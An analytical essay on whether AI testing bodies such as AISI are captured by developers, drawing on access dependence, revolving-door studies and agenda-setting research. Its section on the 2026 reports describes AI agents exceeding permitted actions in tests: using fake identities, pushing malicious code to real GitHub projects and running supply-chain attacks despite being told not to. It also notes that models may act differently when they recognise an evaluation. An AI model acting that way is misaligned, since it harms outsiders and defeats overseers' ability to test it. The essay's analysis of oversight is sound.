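AISI would lose a lot of access if developers stopped cooperating. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, calls AISI a "trusted testing partner" that can disable the filters developers build into their models to block dangerous uses. For the evaluation it describes, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times with those filters off. One was Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company has restricted to selected partners, so AISI could not have tested it through an ordinary account.

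AISI shares its results with developers before a model's release, so they can correct mistakes but also argue for softer wording. A developer that wanted fewer unwelcome findings could also hand over its next model a little later, which would be much less noticeable than refusing access.

The US centre's testing agreements have become harder for the public to examine. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described the centre's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

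Private testers depend on developers too. According to Hatheway, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, gets access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release and receives computing credits from labs it works with. Taxpayers pay for AISI's computing, so AISI is more independent in that respect.

According to press reports, most of the leading developers had still not given AISI models before release in the spring of 2024, months after agreeing at the AI Safety Summit to let governments test them. This history is of limited use now, because AISI had not yet built the reputation that is supposed to make developers want its help.

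The dispute of September 2026 is more informative. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back, which explains the refusal better than retaliation for a critical report that AISI had published in August, mostly about an Anthropic model. Nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, one of the models in question, and a company that wanted to punish AISI would have had no reason to keep the model from everyone else abroad. Still, a company annoyed with AISI might have been glad of the excuse.

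### The reports of August and September 2026

AISI's report of 4 August covered 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents during a cybersecurity test. It named the developers and attributed 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attacked AISI in public. According to Gökmen's *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that AISI had removed the usual safeguards and given the model unrestricted internet access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the model had escaped its secure environment. OpenAI promised to work with the rest of the industry on better practices for risky evaluations. Anthropic called the test conditions "deliberately permissive", a phrase that AISI also used in its report. The company may have been quoting the report, or the two may have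 discussed how to describe the test.

AISI took a good share of the blame, admitting that it had misconfigured the task in some runs, had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened, and had been too slow to reconsider the risks of open internet access. It also urged readers to interpret the incident with caution. A frightened tester might write like this to protect a developer, but so would an honest one whose own set-up had contributed to the problem. The faults seem to have been real, so the report's tone isn't much evidence of fear.

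The decision to publish isn't much evidence of courage either. The agents' actions had affected people outside the test, and AISI had to notify the software platform GitHub and some of its users. The story might well have come out anyway, and AISI would then have looked as if it had covered up its own accident, so B in the illustration was unusually large.

AISI had more choice about its next critical report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, because the tests were entirely simulated and there were no outsiders to notify. The report compared OpenAI's new flagship model unfavourably with two of the company's earlier ones. It noted in OpenAI's favour that the model might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation, and that the company's standard safeguards are meant to block such behaviour. But according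 to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI also warned that some protections could become less reliable as models improve, which a developer is unlikely to have asked it to say.

The circumstances of its release make the September report look a little less bold. OpenAI had already acknowledged AISI's involvement, since the contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, lists separate sections for AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it. AISI's report came out 25 days later, after the attention around the launch had passed, although a long technical report takes time to write. By 28 September the press was reporting that OpenAI might withhold its next models, and if AISI believed those reports, it had less access left to protect.

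The developers' later actions are better evidence than their statements. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic announced on 9 September that it would study the transcripts from AISI's August incident. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that AISI and Anthropic both published analyses on 23 October. The two agreed that Mythos 5 had behaved worst of the models they compared, but they disagreed about why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible explanations were better training and the newer models' ability to tell they were being evaluated. Only the first would be good news for a developer, and a tester anxious to please would probably not have challenged the company's interpretation.

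If OpenAI cut off AISI's access at all, it did not do so for long. On 1 December, within about two months of an embarrassing report, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which included results on a newer OpenAI model. AISI had the same kind of deep access as before, and again tested the company's models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

The view that developers value AISI fits these events better than a simple story of fear does. At the least, AISI was willing to criticise two of its most important partners by name, and neither seems to have punished it severely. That suggests a low q for serious findings about dangerous behaviour, but it is weak evidence about minor findings or about a body with a weaker reputation, such as the US centre.

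### The findings nobody sees

Published criticism can't show what a testing body withheld. Suppose one body makes five serious findings in a year and publishes all of them, while another makes 20 and publishes five. Outsiders see five findings from each and may think the two bodies are equally frank.

The illustration above suggests that the missing reports would not be a random sample. A body that feared losing access would publish its most alarming findings, because these are worth the risk, and drop or soften the moderate ones. Its public record might then look quite critical. AISI's two severe reports in two months are consistent with complete openness, but also with a policy of publishing only findings too serious to withhold.

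Developers may even welcome some alarming findings, because a report that a model is dangerously capable can also advertise it to customers. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools. There is no good evidence for that, and AISI's detailed account of its own mistakes makes it hard to believe. Reports that a company's safeguards barely work, or that it misdescribed its own test results, would be a better test of AISI's independence because they have no such benefit for the company.

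The lists of vulnerabilities in system cards have a similar problem, because developers write the cards. A company gains from reporting that government experts found a weakness it has since fixed. It has much less reason to mention one it chose not to fix. The lists are good evidence that AISI finds real flaws and that developers think it is worth citing, but they can't show how many other findings AISI made.

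Findings can also be missing because a test never took place. AISI could not have criticised Mythos 5.1 while no one outside the United States had it. Testers might avoid a question because they expect the developer to resent the answer, which would leave no suppressed report to leak. But the US centre stopped publishing its assessments because the administration told it to, so its silence since then is not evidence that it fears developers.

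### Can a tester that is open to influence learn more?

Even if dependence on developers softens AISI's judgement somewhat, the public might still be better off than with a tester nobody could influence. *Regulatory capture and quality* (2016) sets out a formal model in which this can happen. In the model, capture means that an industry's efforts shift an official's preferences towards its own. The industry can make two kinds of costly effort. Rent-seeking, such as lobbying dinners, only shifts the official's preferences, while producing information also reduces his uncertainty about policy. The industry has more reason to produce information if it has some hope of winning him over, and might not bother if it has none.

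Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a tester estimates how dangerous a model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size. A tester who is immune to influence has no bias, but she gets little information from the developer and her typical error is 10, so her expected loss is 10² = 100. Another tester gets detailed internal data from the developer, which cuts his typical error to 6, but he also comes to see things the company's way and rates danger 5 points too low. His expected loss is 6² + 5² = 61, so the public is better off with him, and would be until his bias reached 8 points. If the company had influenced him with dinners and given him no data, his expected loss would be 10² + 5² = 125, worse than the immune tester's.

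A company will probably prepare more carefully for its technical discussions with AISI if it thinks a good explanation could change AISI's conclusion. So AISI should want developers to believe that evidence, and only evidence, can persuade it.

The numbers understate the harm from a biased tester in one respect, because they count overestimates and underestimates of danger as equally harmful. Overrating the risk that a model will help someone make a pathogen may delay a launch by a few weeks, but underrating it could be far worse. The public should therefore accept less downward bias from a testing body than from, say, an agency that sets electricity prices.

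A tester who depends on voluntary access hasn't changed her preferences, and her situation differs somewhat from that of a tester who is afraid. A threat gives her no new data, but continued access gives her models, and without them she would know very little. It may be reasonable for her to soften the wording of a minor finding to keep access that will reveal a major one next year, provided that she would publish the major one. The danger is that she will find a reason to hold back the major finding too.

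### Evidence that would settle it

The best evidence on whether AISI softens its findings for fear of losing access would be a complete internal list of those findings, recording how serious the testers thought each one was, whether AISI published it, and why. The fear argument would have little support if AISI published nearly all its serious findings and gave good reasons for withholding the rest. It would be much stronger if AISI often withheld moderate findings about developers whose next models it badly wanted to test.

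Researchers could also compare how AISI treats models it needs permission to test with how it treats open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which developers can't take back after release. If AISI described equally severe flaws more harshly in open-weight models, fear of losing access to the others would be a likely reason. Another possible reason is that many open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which British officials may be readier to criticise. Comparing open and closed models from the same company would avoid this problem, though the company could still withhold its closed models in return for criticism of its open ones.

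Access records would show whether developers retaliate if they listed, for every model, how many days AISI had before launch and which safeguards it could switch off. If Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI less time or shallower access after the 2026 reports, while developers it had not criticised gave as much as before, q would clearly be above zero. The terms of the agreements matter too, especially any right to delay publication or to end access without notice.

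A lack of retaliation would be harder to interpret, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. Developers might not retaliate because they value AISI, or because it takes care not to provoke them. Telling these apart would require knowing what AISI's managers said to each other before they approved a report. A message in which a manager asked whether publication would lose them access to the next model would be strong evidence, as would proof that they had published despite a developer's warning not to.

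## Whether staff drawn from developers bring capture or competence

A tester may go easy on a developer because she fears losing access to its models, but also, more personally, because she used to work there or hopes to. People usually use the term "revolving door", for the movement of staff between a public body and the industry it oversees, as a criticism. But a government that never hired from developers would struggle to find people who could test a frontier model properly, and the hope of a job in industry doesn't always make officials lenient.

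### Three effects of a career in industry

A tester who hopes to work for a developer may treat it leniently. Stigler's theory predicts this, and Laffont and Tirole thought future jobs were a more common reward than cash. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why jobs may work better than bribes. A bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower could expose. Officials can expect a job without any such agreement because they can see how companies have treated helpful officials in the past.

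A tester who used to work for a developer may sympathize with her old colleagues. Kwak's theory predicts that she will believe them too readily, even if she never wants to work for a developer again.

The prospect of an industry job can also make an official tougher. If companies hire former officials for their technical skill, officials can best impress them by being good at finding fault. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, call this the "human capital" hypothesis and trace it to economic models that Che and Salant published in 1995. The hypothesis assumes the same self-interest as Stigler's theory but reaches the opposite conclusion, because it assumes employers are paying for skill.

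| What affects the tester | Theory | Behaviour to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of a later job | Stigler; Laffont and Tirole | Leniency towards companies she might join, especially while they are hiring |
| Sympathy from an earlier job | Kwak | Leniency towards her old employer, whether or not it is hiring |
| A wish to show skill | Che; Salant | More flaws found than her colleagues find, including at companies she might join |

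So the bare fact that a tester left for a developer is consistent with her having been unusually soft or unusually good.

### McCarty on expertise that only the industry has

Nolan McCarty's work suggests that a testing body may lean towards developers even if none of its staff has ever worked for one. His chapter *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013) starts from the debate after the financial crisis, when some reformers wanted to break up the big banks and their opponents wanted the government to stay out. Congress took a middle course and tried to make the agencies better at monitoring banks, which is difficult if nearly everyone who understands the industry works in it.

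In *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), McCarty models a legislature deciding whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, but the agency can learn this only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As the subject becomes more complex, the results move closer to what the firm wants.

An example with invented numbers, much simpler than McCarty's model, shows why. Suppose the harm from a bad rule grows with the square of its distance from the best one, and the firm's preferred rule is always 5 points too lax, for a harm to the public of 25. In a simple industry, an agency that wrote its own rule might typically be wrong by 3 points, for a harm of 9, so it would ignore the firm. In a complex industry, it might be wrong by 8 points, for a harm of 64. The agency would then do better to accept the firm's rule, even though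 it knows the rule is too lax.

Now suppose the agency hires people from the industry. They cut its typical error from 8 points to 4, but their sympathies make its rules 2 points too lax. The expected squared error is 4² + 2² = 20, so the agency no longer has to accept the firm's rule. The recruits have reduced the industry's influence despite their bias. They would stop being worth hiring if their bias reached 3 points, because the expected squared error would then be 25 again.

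McCarty's model also predicts that a firm will put less effort into regulating itself when the agency wants something different, because the agency could use what the firm learns against it. A developer might run fewer internal tests if it expected the results it shares with AISI to lead to stricter rules. Former insiders could do little about that, because they know how their old company worked when they left but not what its next AI model can do.

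### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best evidence that officials do favours for future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file the applications. An examiner typically earns about $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while one with a law degree can start at a firm on as much as $160,000. Examiners can see which firm filed each application because its name is on the cover sheet. Supervisors have to check junior examiners' decisions, but they are busy and mostly approve them.

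Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to their future employers than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points.

This could have an innocent explanation. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe an examiner's decision as

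y = θx + η + ε

where y is how generous she is to a firm, x is how much she wants to work there, and η and ε are what she thinks the application deserves. Capture means that θ is greater than zero. The difficulty is that η can affect x. An examiner who happened to receive excellent applications from one firm might approve more of them and also decide that she would like to work there.

Several checks make that explanation unlikely. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners can't pick out the easy ones. Tabakovic and Wollmann also compared how each examiner treated different firms, which removes the effect of an examiner being lenient to everyone. Examiners who left were more lenient to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they had presumably also looked for work. They were also more lenient to firms near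 their old universities, and they had chosen those universities before they saw any applications. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern.

The advantage for examiners' future employers also varied with the job market, averaging 7.4 percentage points in years of weak private hiring and 16 points in years of strong hiring. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were less important.

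Older research on the Federal Communications Commission found a similar pattern. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) reports Cohen's 1986 finding that commissioners who later joined the industry voted in its favor more often in their final year in office.

Developers are hiring and pay well, so AI testers would face considerable temptation to favour them if they behaved like patent examiners. But a patent examiner decides alone, with little supervision, while AISI's testers work in teams and reviewers approve their methods in advance. An ambitious tester therefore has less chance to do a developer a favour unnoticed.

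### Lawyers who got tougher

The results were quite different for the SEC's trial lawyers, who also leave for law firms. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 of these lawyers, who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 31% had joined private law firms and 58% were still at the SEC.

The researchers judged how aggressive a case was by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer also referred it for criminal prosecution, and whether she charged the chief executive personally. They didn't count wins, because 93% of cases ended in settlements. On average, lawyers who later joined law firms obtained larger damages in cases with damages, and otherwise performed much like their colleagues.

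The difference was greater among lawyers who went to firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. An increase in a firm's specialisation from the middle of the scale to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, and with criminal proceedings being 6.8% more likely and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. These firms seem to want lawyers who know how to build a strong case.

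The study also found some signs of favours. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when the departing lawyer worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined a firm with many former SEC staff. The study covers only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges, so it can't show whether a lawyer persuaded her bosses to leave a future client alone. Similarly, a tester at an AI testing body might score every result severely but steer her team away from running the test that a developer feared most.

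Research on banking supports the skill account less firmly. Lucca and colleagues collected about 35,000 online CVs of current and former bank regulators. If banks rewarded leniency, fewer regulators should have moved to banks when enforcement was strict, but more did. Lucca and colleagues prefer a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which officials learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge.

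Strict enforcement also gives banks a reason to hire people who understand it, however tough they were as regulators. Other kinds of companies do this too. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that firms appointed 10.3–28.9% more former regulators after the rules they faced became one standard deviation more restrictive. So the flow of staff to banks counts against a simple exchange of leniency for jobs, but it doesn't show that the regulators who left had been strict. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent".

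Share prices can't settle the question either. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* covers hiring between 2001 and 2015 and finds that financial firms' shares beat their industry by an average of 0.6% on the day they announced the hiring of a former regulator. Investors evidently valued such hires, but they could have expected the firm to gain expertise or favours.

### Officials who came from the industry

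There is less research on officials' earlier jobs. deHaan and colleagues had information on previous careers for a smaller set of 195 lawyer-case pairs, and found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and everyone else. The Dutch survey of financial supervisors didn't measure what the supervisors let banks do, so it doesn't help here.

Senior officials may matter more than their staff. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) called the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive. They were more concerned that the heads of the SEC's divisions may bring cultural biases with them, according to the summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025). A division head helps decide what everyone else works on, so her sympathies could have a wide effect without showing up in any one lawyer's cases.

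An agency's outlook also depends on whom it doesn't hire. ProMarket reports that in January 2020 none of the middle or upper managers in the SEC's enforcement division had worked for the firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders. In 2019, only five of the division's lawyers had any experience of such lawsuits. The article suggests that this lack of experience may reflect cultural capture, since SEC leaders say the lawsuits are essential. AISI seems to recruit more broadly. According to Mint, its technical staff come from universities and AI safety organisations as well as developers.

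### What would a developer be buying?

Patent examiners and SEC lawyers probably behaved differently because their future employers wanted different things. Patent firms earn their fees by getting patents granted, so they benefit from generous examiners, while firms that defend companies against the SEC need people who can predict what a good prosecutor will do.

Developers employ red-teamers to attack their models before release. A government tester who keeps finding ways past a company's safeguards shows that she can do that job, which makes her a more attractive recruit than a tester who finds nothing. The hope of a job in industry should therefore mostly encourage government red-teamers to test hard.

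The prospect of a job with a developer may affect what testers report differently from how they test. A developer might want someone who finds every flaw and tells only the developer. An ambitious tester could appeal to that developer by testing rigorously but saying little about the flaws in the published report. Something similar may have happened at the patent office, where departing examiners were lenient to future employers, although the patents they granted received 6–9% more citations overall than those granted by their colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to read much into that figure, but it is consistent with one person being both highly competent and partial.

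Managers and policy staff have different incentives. A developer might hire a manager for her friends in government, and a reputation for embarrassing the industry wouldn't help her much in getting the job.

Brezis and Cariolle, in *The revolving door, state connections, and inequality of influence*, use "bureaucratic capital" for the contacts and inside knowledge of complicated rules that officials build up in office and sell afterwards. In their model, the amount that an official chooses to build is

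H = T(τq)^(1/γ)

where T is her years in office, τ her later years in industry, q the price that firms pay, and γ the strength of the constraints on her. If γ is 1, doubling the price doubles the amount she builds. If γ is 2, the same change raises it by only about 41%. Brezis and Cariolle say that every bank comptroller at Israel's central bank in the previous forty years had gone on to a senior job in finance. Former colleagues most often recalled that the comptrollers had issued "unnecessary directives" and been nice to everyone.

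A tester has no rules to complicate, but she knows how AISI's confidential tests work. Even if a developer kept no log of those tests, it could learn much of what a log would show by hiring a former tester, who would still remember the tests after signing a non-disclosure agreement. That would damage the tests even if she had never done anyone a favour.

A government tester's likely next employers are also few. Brezis and Cariolle studied 20 large American banks and found that the top fifth by revenue accounted for about 80% of moves between government and the banks. In AI, the companies that can pay a tester most are largely the ones whose models she has been testing.

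### Moves between developers and the testing bodies

Some senior staff at the US centre once worked for developers. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, is a former OpenAI researcher, but he left the company in 2021 and did not join the centre until 2024. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the centre in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days, too soon to learn how he would have treated his old employer. AISI's leaders have more varied backgrounds. According to Transformer, its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

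Staff have also moved from testing bodies to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US centre, joined Anthropic in 2025. She ran the organisation and did not test models herself, so her move is a better example of a company hiring someone who knows government than of a tester profiting from her skill. It is not evidence that the centre had treated Anthropic leniently.

Recruits who took a pay cut to join AISI know how much they could gain by going back to a developer, but people who cared mostly about money would not have taken the job. The pay gap probably does more harm later, when a tester who joined for a couple of years has a family and a mortgage. Lucca and colleagues found that bank regulators with more education left sooner than others, and that stays became shorter over time. About 88% of regulators who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with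 64% of those who started two decades later.

Conflict-of-interest rules work best on interests that someone can document. US criminal law bars federal employees from official matters that would affect their own finances, or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. A tester at the US centre who was discussing an offer from Anthropic would therefore generally have to stop working on its models. A tester who hoped for an offer but had not begun discussing one could continue, although the patent examiners seem to have been influenced by the hope of a job as well as by actual offers.

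Cooling-off rules restrict what officials do after they leave. Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, could not appear before the agency on behalf of his new law firm's clients for a year, but he could still give "behind-the-scenes" advice, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out. A rule like that would do little at a testing body, because a developer would want a former tester to work on its models and wouldn't need her to appear before AISI. A one-year ban on working for developers would be much stricter, but it might put off good recruits, because a year is a long time to be away from frontier models.

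Testers and developers also share material without anyone changing jobs, as AISI and Anthropic did after the incident of August 2026. AISI releases its testing software, Inspect, to everyone, including developers. Shared tools make it easier for each side to check the other's results, but if both use the same tool, its flaws may lead them to miss the same problems. Their findings would then be more alike even if the testers felt no sympathy for developers.

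### Insiders who left because they were worried

Some former insiders may have left because they thought their company was being reckless, whereas most suspicion of them assumes that they left on good terms. Mint's columnist reports that AISI's staff talk in private about the same worries that led Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, to speak out in September 2026. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The columnist adds that many of AISI's staff want more government intervention.

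This is one columnist's account of private conversations, but it makes sense. Someone who gives up a developer's salary to test models for the government probably thinks the tests are necessary. She also knows which internal checks the company skips when it is in a hurry, which an academic would have to guess. If such people are common at AISI, hiring from developers could produce testers who are harder on the industry than outsiders would be.

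But someone can worry about AI and still trust a particular company. A former Anthropic employee might believe that frontier models are extremely dangerous and also that Anthropic is the most responsible company building them. She might then be stricter with OpenAI than with her old colleagues. A tester convinced that models are dangerous may also read too much into an ambiguous result. Unlike capture, this error would not help developers, but it would still make the findings less reliable.

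### What career records could show

The staffing record shows that people at AISI and the US centre have had opportunities and possible motives to favour developers, but not that they did so. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a list of job moves is only a reason to investigate further. The research on patents and securities can't settle the question, because it found opposite effects at two agencies that both lost staff to law firms.

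A study of AI testers would have to link their careers to what they found. For each finding, AISI would need to record who ran the test, who judged how serious the result was, and where those people had worked before. Several years later, a researcher could add where they worked next. If testers were lenient only toward their old employers, sympathy would be the likely cause. If they were lenient toward the companies that later hired them, and more so when those companies were recruiting heavily, the hope of a job there would be a better explanation.

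Sample size would be a problem for a similar study of AI testers. Tabakovic and Wollmann had a million decisions. For an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference like the one they found, a researcher would need roughly 370 independent decisions from each group of testers, but AISI's first trends report covered only a little over 30 models. Each model produces many findings, but testers judge them in teams, so the findings are not independent and it would often be unclear whose career to count.

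Hiding developers' names from some testers could reveal the influence of old loyalties as well as status. AISI would only have to check whether a company's former employees judged its models more leniently when they saw its name. This would need less data and wouldn't require waiting for anyone to change jobs. But former employees might still recognise a model they had helped to build, and the experiment wouldn't show which tests people had chosen not to run.

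## Who decides what counts as a risk

Hiding developers' names from testers could show whether the testers judge results fairly, but somebody has to choose the tests first. If developers steer that choice in their own favour, a testing body can serve the industry even if every tester is honest.

Political scientists call this kind of influence agenda-setting. The idea owes a lot to Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who argued in 1962 that people can exercise power by keeping a subject from coming up, as well as by winning the argument when it does.

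### Honest results from a badly chosen test

Suppose AISI tests whether a new model helps untrained people with a dangerous laboratory task. Using only the internet, 10% succeed, compared with 22% using the developer's previous model and 25% using the new one. The new model adds 15 percentage points compared with the internet alone, but only 3 compared with its predecessor. Both figures are correct, but a minister who saw only the second would probably not worry. If ten models in a row each added 3 points, every report comparing a model with its predecessor would show a small change, while the total rose by 30 points.

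Whether the new model counts as a serious risk also depends on the threshold AISI chooses. Its gain over the internet is enough if the threshold is 10 points, but not if it is 20.

The choice of metric can make an even bigger difference. Suppose a model breaks into a test network on 10% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

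A report could accurately give either 10% or 88% as its headline figure. The higher figure is more useful to anyone worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

Readers would learn nothing about fraud from any of these figures if the testers had decided to look only at laboratory work and hacking. AISI approves methods in advance, but that doesn't help if the testers chose the wrong risks to examine.

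Developers can also improve these choices, for example by telling AISI that real attackers usually retry. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, agenda-setting is capture only if developers deliberately push the choices away from the public interest.

### What 17 interviews found

The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* raised agenda-setting more often than any other form of industry influence. Kevin Wei, then a fellow at the research organisation RAND, carried out the 17 online interviews in January and February 2024. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and one was with a group.

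Wei and colleagues found their experts through the experts' positions at relevant institutions, published lists of AI policy specialists, web searches and referrals. They looked for a range of backgrounds and ideologies, but the sample was not random, and they did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Three of those ten were in the EU and one was in Britain.

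Wei asked each expert what AI regulation should achieve and what the industry wanted from it. The experts then saw a table of possible channels of influence, and Wei asked them to add any that were missing and say which mattered most at the time. Two of the researchers drew up a coding scheme, the other two independently coded the anonymised transcripts, and the first two settled the disagreements. The researchers describe agreement between the coders as very high but give no statistic.

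| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and shaping university research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers' regard for technical experts and executives | 7 |
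| Media capture | Sponsored content and influence over journalists | 7 |

These figures count the interviews in which experts called a channel important. They don't show how often companies used it or whether it worked. The table also probably prompted some experts to mention channels they would not have thought of themselves.

Most of the experts interviewed did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about its influence. A majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, while only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. One of those three thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. None of the experts suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak says bank regulators identified with finance.

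The interviewees also disagreed about what regulation is for. They named 14 goals between them, and only preventing harm came up in most interviews (15). This makes agenda-setting hard to diagnose, because there is no agreed list of risks to compare with the one policymakers use.

The experts said that companies set the agenda by holding workshops for policymakers about which harms matter most and by publishing their own safety policies, which officials may then treat as the starting point for regulation. An AI ethics researcher complained that attention to generated text and images lets companies avoid questions about policing, surveillance and military use. The researcher also thought that companies had made demographic diversity in generated images the main measure of ethical AI, although it captures very little of the harm.

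A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know more about them. The staffer compared this to disputing a military strategy with the military, using the military's own statistics. AISI is better placed than a congressional office to win such an argument because it specializes in technical detail. But a body of technical experts will tend to ask questions that such experts can answer. An expert at a British think tank worried that companies can turn a political issue in which many groups have a stake into a technocratic one.

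The study is limited evidence about testing bodies. It covers influence on American policy in general, when the US centre was only a few months old, and nobody asked the experts how governments choose their tests. The testing bodies have also hired from developers, so a lack of sympathy with developers among regulators in early 2024 is weak evidence about testers now.

In the news articles that the AI Accountability Lab analysed, attempts to influence ideas and public debate were among the most frequent forms of capture. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires light regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

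However, companies don't seem to dominate every stage of policymaking. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal rule proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material at the comment stage. It is only weak evidence against the idea that companies set the agenda, because an agency has usually decided what the problem is before it asks for comments. One of Wei's European interviewees thought the period before anyone drafts a law was potentially the most important.

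### Comparing the lists of hazards

Developers have their own lists of dangers to test for. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes these as voluntary "if-then" commitments, under which a company will adopt certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. Together, the frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and "misaligned" AI, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions.

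Developers also publish broader technical reports and system cards with each model. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched such documents from 2022 to 2025 for keywords about different harms, covering seven model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and two from Chinese companies.

| Hazard | AISI | US centre | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, in frameworks |
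| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes, in frameworks |
| Models acting autonomously or deceptively | Yes | Not in its stated focus | Yes, in frameworks |
| Child sexual abuse material | Yes, in a team announced in 2025 | Not in its stated focus | Yes, in model documents |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped as a focus in 2025 | Not in its stated focus | Yes, in model documents |
| Loss of skills and addiction | Not a stated priority | Not in its stated focus | Rarely |

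The government lists and the developers' frameworks agree closely about weapons and hacking, though a testing body may test for things that its public descriptions leave out.

Anthropic had published its policy by the end of September 2023, more than a month before AISI launched, so at least one developer's list came first. This is only weak evidence for the theory that testers took their agenda from developers, because governments were worrying about chemical and biological weapons long before language models existed. Anthropic itself borrowed from an older tradition of public safety when it modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on biosafety levels, the grades of precaution that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

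Bias is also hard to explain with that theory. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that discrimination and hate speech had been a primary concern in developers' documents from the beginning. If AISI simply copied developers, it should have kept bias on its list. A more careful version of the theory might be that developers willingly discuss bias but don't hold back a model over it, and that AISI has followed them in treating only the extreme hazards as serious.

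The clearest gap in all the lists is harm from relying on AI too much. People may lose skills they no longer practise or become addicted to a chatbot's company. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that developers said little about either. Researchers also paid little attention, with only ten of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealing with threats to thinking or mental health. The keyword search of titles and abstracts may have missed papers that used other words, but probably not enough to change the result much.

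Developers have an obvious interest in the omission of over-reliance. Chalkidis and Søgaard want chatbots to encourage people to disengage, but see no economic reason for a company to build one that does. This makes over-reliance a more plausible case of agenda-setting by developers than bias.

But over-reliance is also hard to test for. A red team can find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot will explain how to make anthrax, whereas a loss of skill might take months to appear and require a study of real users. A developer that hands over a model shortly before launch can therefore steer AISI's agenda towards hazards that show up quickly, without expressing a view on what AISI should test.

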